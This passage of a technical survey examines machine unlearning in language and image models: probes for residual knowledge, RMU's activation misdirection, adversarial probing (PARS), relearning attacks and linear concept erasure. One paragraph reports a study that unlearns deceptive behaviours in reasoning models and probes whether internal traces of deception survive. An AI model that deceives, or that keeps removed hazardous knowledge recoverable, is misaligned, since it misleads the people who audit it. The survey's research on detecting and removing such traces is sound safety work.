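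Suppose a training answer includes the fact that an author's father was a florist, and a held-out question is about how the father's work shaped the author's novels. The activations for both questions represent the author's name, so the probe can learn to connect that name with words about flowers. It has plenty of capacity to do this, since a readout for Llama 2 7B has 32,000 × 4,096 weights, or about 131 million, while the MUSE questions provide only 80 training examples and 20 test examples. Holding out all the questions about an author or news story together would remove most of this problem.

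The other safeguard is to run the same probe on a model that never trained on the forget set. Reisizadeh and colleagues report scores for the original and unlearned models but none for a retrained one. This control takes little compute for TOFU. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) explains that the benchmark already measures forgetting by comparing the unlearned model with one trained only on the retain set. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) trained such models from several starting points, including Llama 3.2 1B, which Reisizadeh and colleagues probed. The control is harder to run for WMDP because the knowledge it tests comes from pretraining, and repeating pretraining without the relevant texts would take a lot of compute.

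Without a retrained model as a control, the gap between a probe's score and the model's own answers does not measure what training on the forget set left behind. A retrained model could show a similar gap, because its readout was never trained on the answers, while the probe was trained on most of them. Retrained image classifiers did show a gap like this.

Even the stag party example needs this check, because a model that was never trained on the article could plausibly give the same year. The MUSE articles date from after August 2023, but Elton John and David Furnish entered a civil partnership in December 2005, and older news reports covered it widely.

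Comparisons between unlearning methods are more informative than results from a single method, because every probe trains on the same questions. If a probe recovers much more information after one method than after another, what the probe learned from its own training is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

Better-controlled evidence for the main conclusion comes from models' outputs. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) compares unlearned models with a reference model that never learned the facts. Some unlearned models matched the reference on the wordings used in unlearning. On new paraphrases, however, their scores for the forgotten facts differed from the reference's by an average of 2.82 nats in the direction of remembering, a factor of about 17 in probability. For gradient ascent, NPO and one other method that trains on outputs, between 77% and 87% of the resulting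 models still retained the facts by this test. If a paraphrase brings out a fact, the activations must have carried it, so Reisizadeh and colleagues are probably right about methods such as NPO, although their own experiment lacks the control needed to establish this.

Traces inside a model also seem to matter in practice. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) measured residual knowledge in the representations of models with up to 7 billion weights. The measure correlated strongly with how often attacks on the unlearned models succeeded.

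### Representation Misdirection for Unlearning

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues developed alongside WMDP, computes its loss from the model's activations rather than its output. Training updates one copy of the model while a second copy stays frozen.

1. Choose a fairly early layer ℓ. For Zephyr 7B, which has 32 layers, Li and colleagues chose layer 7.
2. Draw a vector u whose entries are random numbers between 0 and 1, scale it to length 1, and keep it fixed from then on.
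3. Run hazardous texts through the updated copy. For each token, penalise the squared distance between its activations at layer ℓ and the target c·u, where the coefficient c sets the target's length.
4. Run harmless texts through both copies, and penalise the squared distance between their activations at layer ℓ.
5. Adjust the weights to reduce the weighted sum of the two penalties, changing only layer ℓ and the two layers before it.

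With h_u for the activations of the updated copy at layer ℓ and h_o for those of the frozen original, the loss is

L = E_forget ‖h_u(t) − c·u‖² + α E_retain ‖h_u(t) − h_o(t)‖²,

where E is the average over the tokens t of each set of texts. For Zephyr 7B, c was 6.5 and α was 1,200. The direction of u is less random than it sounds. Because all the entries are positive, two independent draws in a layer with thousands of activations have a cosine of about 0.75.

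The hazardous texts were biology papers and passages from GitHub, and the harmless ones came from Wikipedia. On WMDP, where guessing would give 25%, RMU reduced Zephyr's accuracy from 63.7% to 31.2% in biology and from 44.0% to 28.2% in computer security. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. The drop was concentrated in subjects close to the hazardous material, and the model also lost introductory knowledge of virology and computer security.

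### Lower confidence, and a coefficient that grows with depth

Dang, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, tried to explain why this makes a model fail. They assume that RMU has worked well, so that every token of a hazardous text has activations c·u + ε at layer ℓ, with a small random error ε. Let g stand for all the layers after ℓ and W for the readout. To a first approximation, the logits are then

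W g(c·u) + W J ε,

where J describes how g responds to small changes in its input. The first term is the same for every hazardous prompt. Only the second differs between prompts, and under the assumption it is just noise. The logits therefore contain almost nothing about the question, and the model produces wrong or meaningless text.

This explains the loss of content better than the loss of confidence. The constant term W g(c·u) could in principle strongly favour one token, which the model would then repeat with high confidence. To measure confidence, Dang and colleagues recorded the largest logit at each of 30 generated tokens for 3,260 WMDP questions. After RMU, the values were lower and more tightly clustered. The largest logit is only a rough measure of confidence, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged.

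Dang and colleagues also examined how the coefficient c should vary with depth. When they kept c at 6.5 and moved RMU through the layers of Zephyr 7B, it worked in layers 3 to 10 and largely failed in layers 11 to 31. Activations get longer with depth. In the early layers, those for hazardous texts started out shorter than c and grew towards it during training, while in the later layers they were already longer than c and hardly changed. The loss allows them to shrink towards the target, so this is an observation about training and not a proof. Deeper layers also responded less to a fixed amount of noise, which is another reason to use a larger coefficient there.

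Adaptive RMU replaces RMU's fixed coefficient c with β‖h_o(x)‖, a multiple of the length of the original model's activations for the same text. With β = 5, the target is five times as long as the original activations at every layer. This lowered accuracy on WMDP by a further 14.3% in biology and 6.6% in computer security, averaged over the layers. At layer 7, accuracy in biology fell from 28.8% with ordinary RMU to 23.7%, and MMLU accuracy fell from 56.8% to 55.0%.

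The best layer for unlearning may depend on what the model has to forget. Dosajh and Sanghi (2025), in *Mr. Snuffleupagus at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, used Adaptive RMU to remove invented biographies with phone numbers and addresses, among other texts, from the 16-layer model OLMo 1B. They tried every set of three consecutive layers and got the best overall score from layers 12 to 14, counting from 0. They conclude that such facts are easier to unlearn from later layers than hazardous knowledge is. However, layers 12 to 14 had the best overall score because of their 0.835 on membership inference. Layers 5 to 7 did better on the forgetting and retention tasks, scoring 0.637 against 0.565.

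### Misdirection

Ren and colleagues classify RMU as suppression because it aims to control the model's behaviour, not to remove knowledge. But RMU moves activations to values that neither the original model nor a retrained one would produce, and the later layers can no longer use them. This effect could be called *misdirection*, to distinguish it from suppression, which would leave the original activations in place and change the readout, and from deletion, which would make them resemble a retrained model's.

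Misdirection can ruin a model's output and still leave information in its activations. Suppose there are two activations and the second holds a fact, so the original values are (0, 1) or (0, −1). Misdirection adds 10 to the first number, which gives (10, 1) or (10, −1). Transformer layers usually rescale their input to a standard length. If that length is 1, the next layer receives about (0.995, 0.0995) or (0.995, −0.0995). The fact's signal is now about a tenth as strong, and it sits beside a large signal that the later layers were not trained to handle. A new probe can still read the fact perfectly by giving the second number ten times the weight.

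If RMU training reached its target exactly, both activations would be (10, 0), and that layer would lose the fact along with everything else about the prompt, including what a retrained model would still represent. By the standard of retraining, this would be an extreme case of over-unlearning. A retrained model would process a question about viruses normally and give a fluent wrong answer, whereas RMU can produce gibberish.

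Three findings suggest that much of RMU's effect in practice comes from an added disturbance of this kind. First, Li and colleagues began with a version that steered activations towards those of a novice in the subject. They found that it worked because it made the activations longer, not because of the direction, so they switched to a random vector. Second, RMU doesn't change the weights after layer ℓ, which in Zephyr 7B include 24 layers and the readout. Any knowledge stored there remains, and the model fails because these layers receive input they can't use. Third, *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaced the random vector with one that represents truthfulness. The resulting models scored higher on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods, and still lost accuracy on WMDP. The later layers evidently respond to the added vector as they would to a meaningful signal.

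Some later variants make the disturbance more explicit. One version in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) sets the target to the original activations plus a random vector, so the original content is part of the target. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU for pushing in a direction unrelated to the forget set, and concentrates the push on the most important activations. The direction it uses is also random, with every entry either +1 or −1.

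RMU probably removes some knowledge as well as disturbing the model's activations. It overwrites weights in three layers, and some of those weights probably contributed to the model's knowledge. Researchers have recovered much of the hazardous knowledge from an RMU model, but not all of it. The proportions of disturbance and real loss probably depend on the model, the layer and the coefficient.

### Linear and generative probes disagree

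Li and colleagues tested RMU with linear probes at every layer. They trained each probe to pick the right answer out of four on half of the WMDP questions in biology and computer security, and tested it on the other half. The probes did only slightly better than chance, and Li and colleagues concluded that the probes could not extract the unlearned information. Reisizadeh and colleagues used generative probes and found nearly the opposite in biology. RMU had the lowest multiple-choice accuracy of the methods they compared, 31.2% against 41.6% for SimNPO and 42.5% for NPO, yet their probes recovered substantially more information after RMU than after SimNPO or NPO.

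Linear and generative probes differ in their task. Both are linear maps from activations to scores, since a generative probe is a copy of the readout. A linear probe needs activations that already mark one option as correct to choose between A, B, C and D. The model would have to retrieve the relevant knowledge and compare it with all four options, and RMU disrupts the layers that would do this. The probe can therefore fail even if the knowledge survives in pieces. A generative probe only has to find words associated with the question, and each word it produces passes through the network again and can help it find the next.

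A generative probe can also score well more easily than a four-way linear probe, because it has thousands of times as many weights and the rating scale gives partial credit. After training on most of the answers, it has learned the subject's vocabulary and can write something plausible. The expected score from guessing is known for multiple-choice questions, but for free-form answers that baseline has to be measured on a model without the knowledge. Reisizadeh and colleagues call their probe "strictly stronger", but a higher score could mean either that the probe is more sensitive to the knowledge that remains or that it learned more during its own training.

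The ranking of the methods is harder to dismiss, because all the biology probes used the same training questions. RMU's activations probably did keep more usable content than those of NPO and SimNPO, which may have removed more knowledge or merely damaged the activations more. RMU's result on TOFU adds to the doubts about the method. With one answer per question, it leaked less than the original model (17.4 against 26.7), but with 64 random answers it leaked more (96.7 against 84.3). Lower confidence could contribute to this by making the sampled answers more varied, which gives them more chances to include the right one.

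A probe's failure does not prove that a model has forgotten a text. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) trained linear probes to distinguish passages a model had memorized from paraphrases of the same length and style. Any probe can separate a single pair from the tokens alone, so the paper tested whether one probe works across different passages. Removing the direction that this probe used made the local signal collapse, but the model still recited the text.

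### Newer and reasoning models

RMU is still a common point of comparison. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) compares its method with RMU on Llama 3 8B and Yi 34B, and measures forgetting by multiple-choice accuracy on WMDP. These scores don't show whether a method has deleted the knowledge or misdirected the model's activations.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, make some of the hidden content visible. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) applied RMU to a Qwen model with 14 billion weights that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1. The final answers on WMDP showed forgetting, but sensitive content remained in the reasoning. The model can write such content only if its activations carry it, so no probe is needed to show that it was still there. *REDaCT* (2026) accordingly defines unlearning for these models as removing the forget set's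 influence from both the reasoning and the answer, though both are outputs rather than hidden states.

*Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) probed the hidden states of two reasoning models, QwQ and R1, although the unlearning targeted a behaviour rather than a body of facts. Linear probes were trained at every eighth layer to distinguish prompts under two contrasting conditions. They were right 99% of the time before unlearning and 93% to 99% afterwards. At layer 8, the direction separating the conditions changed little, with a cosine similarity of 0.88 for QwQ and 0.95 for R1. At layer 56, the average position along the separating direction changed sign, from +176 to −171 in QwQ and from +210 to −126 in R1.

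The models therefore still distinguished the two conditions early on but responded to them differently near the end, much as the multilingual comparison found for facts. But the conditions consist of different text, so a model that had never learned the deceptive behaviour could probably distinguish them too. A probe that predicts which prompts bring out the behaviour would be more relevant, but such a probe did barely better than chance even before unlearning. The paper therefore leaves open whether an internal precursor of the behaviour survives.

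## Training the representation itself to forget

RMU acts on a hidden layer, but it steers the activations to an arbitrary point that there is no reason to expect a retrained model to reach. Other methods target the forgotten data more directly. They restrict which weights can change, tie the readout to the activations, or add a loss computed from the activations themselves.

### Choosing which weights to change

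SalUn is based on the idea that some weights matter more to the forget set than others. If so, updating the right weights might make the hidden layers forget too, without any new loss. Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*. They made ResNet-18 classifiers forget one class at a time by training on random labels for that class and correct labels for the rest. One version updated only the half of the weights that SalUn selects, another updated a random half, and a third updated all of them. They kept the starting model, loss and learning rate the same, and compared the versions on ten classes with three seeds on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

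The choice of weights made almost no difference. On CIFAR-10, all three versions cut accuracy on the forgotten class to 0%. To see what was left in the activations, Habbati and colleagues averaged the final activations of five images from the forgotten class, then assigned held-out images to the class with the nearest average. This recovered 93.2% of the forgotten class with SalUn's choice, 93.9% with the random half and 93.6% with all the weights, compared with 41.5% for a retrained model. Linear probes of the three versions differed by at most 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.6 on CIFAR-100.

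Habbati and colleagues attribute this to the concentration of the gradient. On CIFAR-10, about 92% of the squared length of the forget-set gradient lies in the last two of ResNet-18's four layer groups and the readout, so every choice of weights leads to an update in the same region. But those layers hold about 94% of the weights in the standard ResNet-18, so a gradient spread evenly over the whole network would have about the same share there. On CIFAR-100 the measured share is about 81%, less than an even spread would give.

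Another experiment in the same paper further weakens the explanation. Habbati and colleagues froze the fourth group and the readout, so only the earlier layers could change. Accuracy on the forgotten class still fell to between 0% and 4% in all 60 runs. On CIFAR-10, a linear probe identified 96.8% of the class's images, compared with 98.0% after SalUn and 91.8% after retraining. Since the readout was frozen, the class's activations must have crossed its decision boundaries. They evidently moved together and stayed separable from those of the other classes.

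The same experiment also exposed a weakness in the nearest-average test. On CIFAR-100, the test recovered about 25% of the forgotten class after SalUn or retraining, but 59% when only the early layers had changed. The linear probe recovered 92.5% of the class after SalUn and 87.4% after retraining, so the match between the two methods on the nearest-average test was partly an artefact of that test.

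All the versions used the same output-based loss, which the network can lower without dissolving the class, whichever layers are updated. Habbati and colleagues conclude that a method needs a new objective, and that applying the old one to different layers is not enough. Their results support this for one loss on one small network, but they tested no objective that acts on the activations, so the experiments don't show that such objectives work.

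RepSelect, which Sondej and colleagues published in June 2026, is also selective, but it removes the top principal components of the weight gradients, which are the directions in which the gradients vary most. The results on SalUn don't directly apply to RepSelect because SalUn's mask keeps or drops individual weights, while each principal component combines many of them.

### Tying the readout to the class means

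Gao and colleagues keep the existing unlearning losses but stop the readout from turning away. Their method works as follows:

1. Run all the training images through the network, including those of the forgotten class, and compute the average final activations μ_k of each class k.
2. Compute μ̄, the average of these class means, and set each readout vector to w_k = (μ_k − μ̄) / ‖μ_k − μ̄‖.
3. Freeze the readout and train the other layers for one pass through the data with any unlearning loss.
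4. Recompute the means and the readout, and repeat.

The extra cost is one run of the data through the network per pass.

With the tied readout, if activations are measured from μ̄, the average score of class k's images for their own class is w_k · (μ_k − μ̄) = ‖μ_k − μ̄‖. This score cannot be negative, so to forget the class, the network has to move it closer to the others or scatter its images among them. With an ordinary readout, the network could make the score negative by reversing w_k.

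Gao and colleagues combined the tied readout with five unlearning methods. One of them, UNSIR, first trains on noise designed to maximise the loss on the forgotten class, then repairs the damage by training on retained data. The table shows accuracy on one forgotten class of CIFAR-10. A retrained model scores 0% at the output and 77.4% with the probe.

| Method | Output, ordinary readout | Output, tied readout | Probe, ordinary readout | Probe, tied readout |
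|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labelling | 0.0% | 80.7% | 92.5% | 85.7% |
| SalUn | 0.0% | 78.1% | 92.6% | 84.7% |
| NegGrad+ | 0.0% | 54.5% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| SCRUB | 0.0% | 33.8% | 74.8% | 60.7% |
| UNSIR | 0.5% | 12.9% | 85.3% | 31.2% |

Gao and colleagues write that the tied versions consistently leave less for a probe to find than retraining does. Their own results contradict this. On CIFAR-10, random labelling and SalUn stay above the retrained model's 77.4%. Across all five methods and the six combinations of dataset and number of forgotten classes, the tied version scored below the retrained model in 19 cases out of 30. Only UNSIR did so in all six settings. (Whether a score below the retrained model's is desirable depends on the aim, as discussed earlier.)

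The comparison with ordinary readouts isn't well controlled either. For random labelling on CIFAR-10, the tied version used a learning rate 20 times as high as the ordinary version, and for SCRUB the rate was 50 times as high. Larger updates could explain some of the drop in probe accuracy. With equal learning rates, tying the readout made practically no difference for NegGrad+ but cut probe accuracy by 54 points for UNSIR. So tying the readout can have a large effect of its own, but the effect depends heavily on the unlearning method.

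After random labelling with a tied readout, the network still classifies 80.7% of the forgotten class correctly, so its outputs show much less forgetting than before. This is probably because the readout is frozen only during each pass and recomputed between passes. The network can move the whole class away from its readout vector, but if the images stay together, the next recomputation points the vector at them again. This would fit the frozen-layer experiment, in which random labels moved a class without breaking it up. A developer could still reduce the output accuracy on the forgotten class to zero by deleting its output unit at the end.

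The constraint applies only to the last hidden layer. Gao and colleagues suggest extending it to earlier layers, since other researchers have observed neural collapse there too.

### Collapsing the retained classes

COLA, short for "collapse and align", is a two-phase method that Jeon and colleagues proposed alongside IDI. It does not use the forget set.

The collapse phase trains the layers before the readout with the supervised contrastive loss, which Khosla and colleagues introduced in 2020. Let zᵢ be the activations for image i, rescaled to length 1, and let P(i) be the other images of its class in the batch. In its standard form, the loss is

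L = −Σᵢ (1/|P(i)|) Σ_{p∈P(i)} log [ exp(zᵢ · z_p / τ) / Σ_{a≠i} exp(zᵢ · z_a / τ) ],

where a runs over all the other images in the batch and the constant τ, called the temperature, controls how strongly the loss reacts to small differences. The loss falls when images of the same class move together and images of different classes move apart. COLA computes it on retained images only. Jeon and colleagues chose not to scatter the forgotten images directly, because this could damage the model. They expect the forgotten images to fall into the retained clusters as those clusters shrink. The align phase then trains the whole network to classify the retained images, so that the readout fits the new activations.

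On CIFAR-10 with one forgotten class, COLA took 4.9 minutes and retraining took 155. COLA had an IDI of 0.010 and a test accuracy of 95.4%, compared with 95.6% for the retrained model. Plain fine-tuning, which also trains only on the retain set but has no collapse phase, had an IDI of 0.671, so most of COLA's reduction in IDI seems to come from the collapse phase. That phase mattered less on ImageNet with five forgotten classes, where fine-tuning had an IDI of 0.102 and COLA had an IDI of 0.040.

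However, neither loss requires the forgotten images to join the other clusters. Suppose airplanes are the forgotten class, and the nine retained classes of CIFAR-10 form perfectly tight clusters, spread as far apart as possible. These clusters occupy eight dimensions. The airplanes could all lie together in a ninth, where a linear probe would recognise them all, and the contrastive loss on the retained images would still be at its minimum. The align phase would not need to move the airplanes either. An original model that has undergone neural collapse starts close to this arrangement. The cosine between any two retained class means only has to change from −1/9, the best value for ten classes, to −1/8, the best value for nine.

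COLA therefore relies on a side effect of training, which may depend on the learning rate, the number of passes and the number of forgotten classes. This could be one reason *Erase at the Core* reported a far worse IDI for COLA than Jeon and colleagues did.

The expected side effect would also mean something different for individual photographs. If the forget set holds a few airplanes and the retain set holds thousands more, the forgotten airplanes would fall into the airplane cluster. A retrained model would probably put most of them there too, but their position there would be little evidence of whether the activations still reveal which photographs were in the training data.

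### A loss at every stage

*Erase at the Core* adds a loss on the forgotten images and applies it at several depths. ResNet-50 has four stages, each a group of layers. The method attaches a small auxiliary network to each of the first three stages, with more layers at earlier stages. It first trains these auxiliary networks on all the data with the supervised contrastive loss, keeping the main network frozen. During unlearning, it trains the main and auxiliary networks together. The auxiliary networks are not needed afterwards.

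At each stage l, let zᵢ be the output of the auxiliary network for image i, rescaled to length 1. (At the last stage, zᵢ comes directly from the final activations.) The paper gives the forgetting loss as

L_forget(l) = −(1/(|F||R|)) Σ_{i∈F} Σ_{j∈R} log exp(zᵢ · zⱼ / τ),

where F is the forget set and R the retain set. It falls as forgotten images become more similar to retained ones. The retain loss L_retain(l) is the usual classification loss on retained images, computed with a separate readout at each stage. The total is

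L = Σₗ wₗ (1.5 L_forget(l) + 1.5 L_retain(l)), with w = (0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 1.0).

The weights grow with depth because deeper layers carry more of the information that distinguishes classes.

The logarithm and the exponential cancel, so the forgetting loss simplifies to

L_forget(l) = −(1/τ) z̄_F · z̄_R,

where z̄_F and z̄_R are the average vectors of the forget set and the retain set. Every forgotten image therefore gets a push towards the same point, the average of the retained images, apart from the effect of rescaling to length 1. A retrained model would instead scatter the images among the retained classes they resemble. The common push should make the forgotten classes as a group harder to distinguish from the retained ones, but it does little to mix the forgotten classes with one another.

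The main results match the first expectation. With 100 random ImageNet classes to forget, the method reached 0% accuracy on them and an absolute IDI of 0.051, compared with 0.403 for an earlier method that uses a contrastive loss only at the last hidden layer. It was less accurate on test images from the retained classes, at 73.8%, compared with 75.5% for the earlier method and 77.6% for the retrained model. The scores were weaker in other tests, with an absolute IDI of 0.291 for ten CIFAR-100 classes and 0.477 for 100 ImageNet classes in Swin-Tiny, an image transformer.

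One experiment used bird photographs to examine what the method leaves behind. Its forget set was the 100 ImageNet classes most similar to CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. The paper then classified each CUB photograph by species, giving it the most common label among its five nearest neighbours in the final activations.

| Model | Accuracy on bird species | Absolute IDI | Test accuracy on retained classes |
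|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.0% | 1 | 75.9% |
| Retrained | 22.8% | 0 | 74.3% |
| COLA | 28.9% | 0.802 | 72.4% |
| *Erase at the Core* | 45.5% | 0.203 | 72.1% |

Retraining without the 100 classes roughly halved the accuracy on bird species. After unlearning with *Erase at the Core*, the activations separated the species slightly better than the original model's did, even though, judging by the IDI, most of the forget-set information seemed to be gone. COLA had a poor IDI, but its result on birds was much closer to the retrained model's. The bird test depends on fine distinctions among images like the forgotten ones, which the IDI does not measure. A loss that pushes all the forgotten images in one direction could well lower the IDI while leaving these distinctions intact.

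The paper also varied the weights to measure how much each depth contributes. Equal weights raised the absolute IDI from 0.051 to 0.222, and giving the largest weight to the first stage raised it to 0.328. Dropping the first two stages and weighting the last two equally gave 0.100, so most of the benefit comes from the deeper half of the network. The retain loss at the intermediate stages also helps, since applying it only at the end gave 0.205. The same multi-stage scheme helped little when added to COLA and DUCK, which both act on the last hidden layer. COLA's IDI improved only from 0.867 to 0.846 and DUCK's from 0.538 to 0.511, so supervision at many depths evidently does not fix a loss that leaves most of the information in place.

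The method also takes a lot of compute. On ImageNet, the auxiliary networks train for 80 passes through the full dataset and the unlearning takes another 20, while training ResNet-50 from scratch took 182. The 80 passes take less compute than ordinary ones because the main network is frozen, and a developer could run them before any deletion request arrives. Even so, the method saves much less compute over retraining than COLA, which needed only three passes.

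### Training against a reader

The losses so far specify how activations should be arranged, and a probe is used only after training to test whether the forgotten information can still be read from them. An adversarial method trains a probe alongside the network. The probe learns to read the forgotten information from the activations, and the network learns to make the probe fail.

Sepahvand and colleagues took this approach in SURE (2025), which is unrelated to the method of the same name in the MUSE experiments. Here the reader is a small classifier trained to distinguish the activations of forget-set examples from those of held-out examples of the same kind. The network trains to make the two indistinguishable, while ordinary training on the retain set preserves its accuracy. This objective suits privacy, because the activations for a forgotten photograph only have to resemble those for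 a photograph the network was never trained on, and they may still describe what the photograph shows.

Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression (PARS), which Reisizadeh and colleagues propose for language models, has a more demanding reader. It uses their generative probes, the copies of the readout that learn to produce the forgotten text from a hidden layer. Let θ be the model's weights, φₗ the weights of the probe at layer l, and Lₗ(θ, φₗ) the probe's loss on the forget set. This is the same loss as in their probing experiments, except that it is an average over all the tokens of each text instead of a sum over the tokens of an answer. If S is the chosen set of layers, PARS solves

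min_θ max_φ [ L_f(θ) + α L_r(θ) − (β/|S|) Σ_{l∈S} Lₗ(θ, φₗ) ].

L_f is the NPO loss on the forget set, L_r is the ordinary training loss on the retain set, and α and β set the balance. Because of the minus sign, the inner maximisation finds the probes that read the forgotten text best. The outer minimisation then changes the model so that even these probes do badly.

Using the best probe in the formula avoids one problem with gradient ascent, whose loss can grow without limit. A probe whose weights are all zero gives every token the same probability. With the 32,000 tokens of Llama 2 7B, its loss is log 32,000, or about 10.4, whatever the activations are. The best probe's loss can't be higher than that, so once it reaches this value, distorting the activations further can't increase it. In practice the probes are only approximately optimal, so the limit is approximate too.

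Reisizadeh and colleagues placed the probes at layers 8, 10, 12 and 14 for TOFU, and at layers 24, 26, 28 and 30 for MUSE. PARS adds a term to NPO, so NPO is the natural comparison. Relearning here means 75 steps of further training on a small part of the forget set.

| Measure | Original | NPO | PARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, forgotten questions | 26.7 | 18.6 | 13.0 |
| TOFU, leakage in 64 sampled answers | 84.3 | 75.9 | 73.7 |
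| TOFU, forgotten questions after relearning | – | 20.4 | 20.4 |
| TOFU, retained questions | 30.9 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| MUSE, verbatim text | 56.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| MUSE, forgotten questions | 63.7 | 41.3 | 40.1 |
| MUSE, verbatim text after relearning | – | 41.5 | 26.8 |
| MUSE, forgotten questions after relearning | – | 50.1 | 45.3 |
| MUSE, retained questions | 55.2 | 41.8 | 41.7 |

The paper's list of contributions overstates these results. It describes the forgetting on TOFU as perfect, but the score is 13.0, about half the original model's. It lists an 82.7% reduction in leakage over 64 answers, but the drop from 84.3 to 73.7 is 13%. For MUSE after relearning, it lists improvements of 61% for verbatim text and 19% for questions over SAM, the variant of NPO designed to resist relearning. SAM scored 41.3 and 50.1 on these measures, so the reductions are 35% and 10%.

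The improvement over NPO on verbatim text in MUSE is still substantial, and the model retained no less knowledge than with NPO. The other gains are modest, and on TOFU the advantage disappeared after relearning. The extra term added about two hours of training on each benchmark and increased the memory needed by an estimated 15% on MUSE and 50% on TOFU.

PARS may also remove too much. The probe's loss counts every token of the forgotten text, including ordinary words that any competent language model could predict from context. Raising that loss can therefore damage the model's general knowledge of English as well as what it learned from the forget set, and only the retain loss limits this. Such damage seems to explain one result on TOFU from Min-K%++, a membership test that measures how many standard deviations a text's least likely tokens fall below the model's average prediction. The original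 model scored −1.8 on the forget set, the other unlearned models scored between −3.1 and −6.3, and PARS scored −104.6. Reisizadeh and colleagues count a lower score as better, but a score this extreme could reveal which text the developer deleted, as SCRUB's unusually large errors did for images. They don't report a score for a retrained model, which would show whether PARS's score is too low.

The evidence that PARS clears the hidden layers comes largely from the same kind of probe that it trains against. On the stag party question, a new probe of this kind at layer 28 no longer produced the correct year after PARS. That is encouraging, but layer 28 is one of the four layers that PARS protected on MUSE.

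No adversarial loss can guarantee success against readers stronger than its own. Let Φ be the family of probes used in training, and Φ′ a larger family that includes it. The best probe in Φ′ is at least as good as the best in Φ:

min_{φ∈Φ′} L(θ, φ) ≤ min_{φ∈Φ} L(θ, φ).

Training raises the right-hand side but can leave the left-hand side low. PARS uses linear probes that each read a single layer, so a nonlinear probe or one that combines layers might still recover the text.

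A nonlinear probe can recover a fact perfectly even when the best linear probe does no better than chance. Suppose that two activations are each +1 or −1 at random, and that they have the same sign when a certain fact is true and opposite signs when it is false. Under the log loss that PARS uses, the best linear probe assigns a probability of one half to both true and false, whatever the activations are, while a probe that multiplies the two activations is right every time.

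## Removing directions and features from activations

A developer can find the part of the activations that represents the target and remove it directly, instead of training the network until its activations change. The calculation often needs only a few averages and a matrix multiplication. It is simplest when the target corresponds to a direction, meaning that a weighted sum of the activations shows whether the target is present.

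### Linear erasure

These methods grew out of research on concept erasure, which tries to hide an attribute such as gender from anyone who reads the activations. Let Z be the label to hide. When the goal is to forget a class of images, Z is 1 for images in that class and 0 for all others.

*Null It Out* (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It trains a linear classifier to predict Z from the activations x, then removes the part of x that lies along the classifier's weight vector w:

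x′ = x − w (w · x) / (w · w).

That classifier can no longer predict Z, but a new one often can by using another direction. INLP therefore trains another classifier on the projected activations, projects again, and repeats. Each round removes a dimension, along with any unrelated information in it. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) replaced the loop with a single projection along the difference between the two groups' average activations. On word vectors, this hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the similarities between words less.

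LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, also needs only one step. *LEACE* (2023) derives it as the edit that changes the activations least, in average squared distance, while making their covariance with Z zero. Let μ be the average of all the activations, Σ their covariance matrix, and d the difference between the average for Z = 1 and the average for Z = 0. For a yes-or-no label, the formula reduces to

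x′ = x − d · [dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [dᵀΣ⁻¹d].

Each input's activations move parallel to the line between the two groups' averages, by an amount that depends on how strongly they indicate Z. Afterwards, the two groups have the same average.

Equal averages are exactly the condition for defeating linear probes. Suppose both groups have the average m, and a probe computes the score s(x) = w · x + b. Its average score is then w · m + b in both groups. For any convex loss ℓ, such as squared error or the usual log loss, the average loss in each group is at least the loss at the average score:

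E[ℓ(s(x), Z) | Z] ≥ ℓ(w · m + b, Z).

The right-hand side is the loss of a probe that outputs w · m + b for every input, so no linear probe can achieve a lower loss than the best constant guess.

Here is an example with two activations and two inputs in each group.

| Edit | Forgotten class | Other inputs | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (5, 3), (−1, −3) | (−1, 1), (−3, −1) | 0 |
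| INLP, one round | (4, 4), (−2, −2) | (0, 0), (−2, −2) | 2 |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0), (0, 0) | (0, 0), (0, 0) | 14 |
| Projection along d | (0, 3), (0, −3) | (0, 1), (0, −1) | 9 |
| LEACE | (3, 3), (−3, −3) | (1, 1), (−1, −1) | 4 |

Before any edit, the first number minus the second is 2 for the forgotten class and −2 for the others, so the best linear classifier uses the direction (1, −1). Projecting along this direction leaves class averages of (1, 1) and (−1, −1), which a new classifier can still partly separate. Another round removes everything that is left. The projection along d and LEACE both make the class averages equal, but LEACE changes the activations less than half as much as that projection does.

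The forgotten class is still easy to identify after LEACE. The first number in its activations is ±3, and in the others it is ±1, so a probe that squares this number is right every time. Linear probes can also still be useful if they are judged by accuracy instead of loss. The rule "forgotten if the first number is above 2" is right for three of the four inputs, the same 75% that Bhattacharjee and colleagues find in a similar example. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) adds that a linear score can still help rank the inputs when the averages are equal.

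*Shielded Representations* (2023) extends the idea to nonlinear readers. It trains a small neural network as the probe, with a score f(x) that is zero when the probe is undecided, and moves each input's activations by

x′ = x − f(x) ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖².

If f were linear near x, this step would bring the score to exactly zero. The method repeats the step with newly trained probes. Like adversarial training, it offers no guarantee against probes more powerful than the ones it used.

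### A guarantee for one layer

Bhattacharjee and colleagues designed a projection edit specifically to study unlearning. It works as follows:

1. Compute the average μ_R and covariance Σ_R of a layer's activations on the retain set, and rescale all activations to z = Σ_R^(−1/2)(x − μ_R). The retained data now vary equally in every direction.
2. Average the matrix zzᵀ over the forget set. Its top k eigenvectors are the directions in which the forgotten data lie farthest from the retained average, in squared distance.
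3. Remove these k directions from z, undo the rescaling, and multiply the combined operation into the layer's weights.

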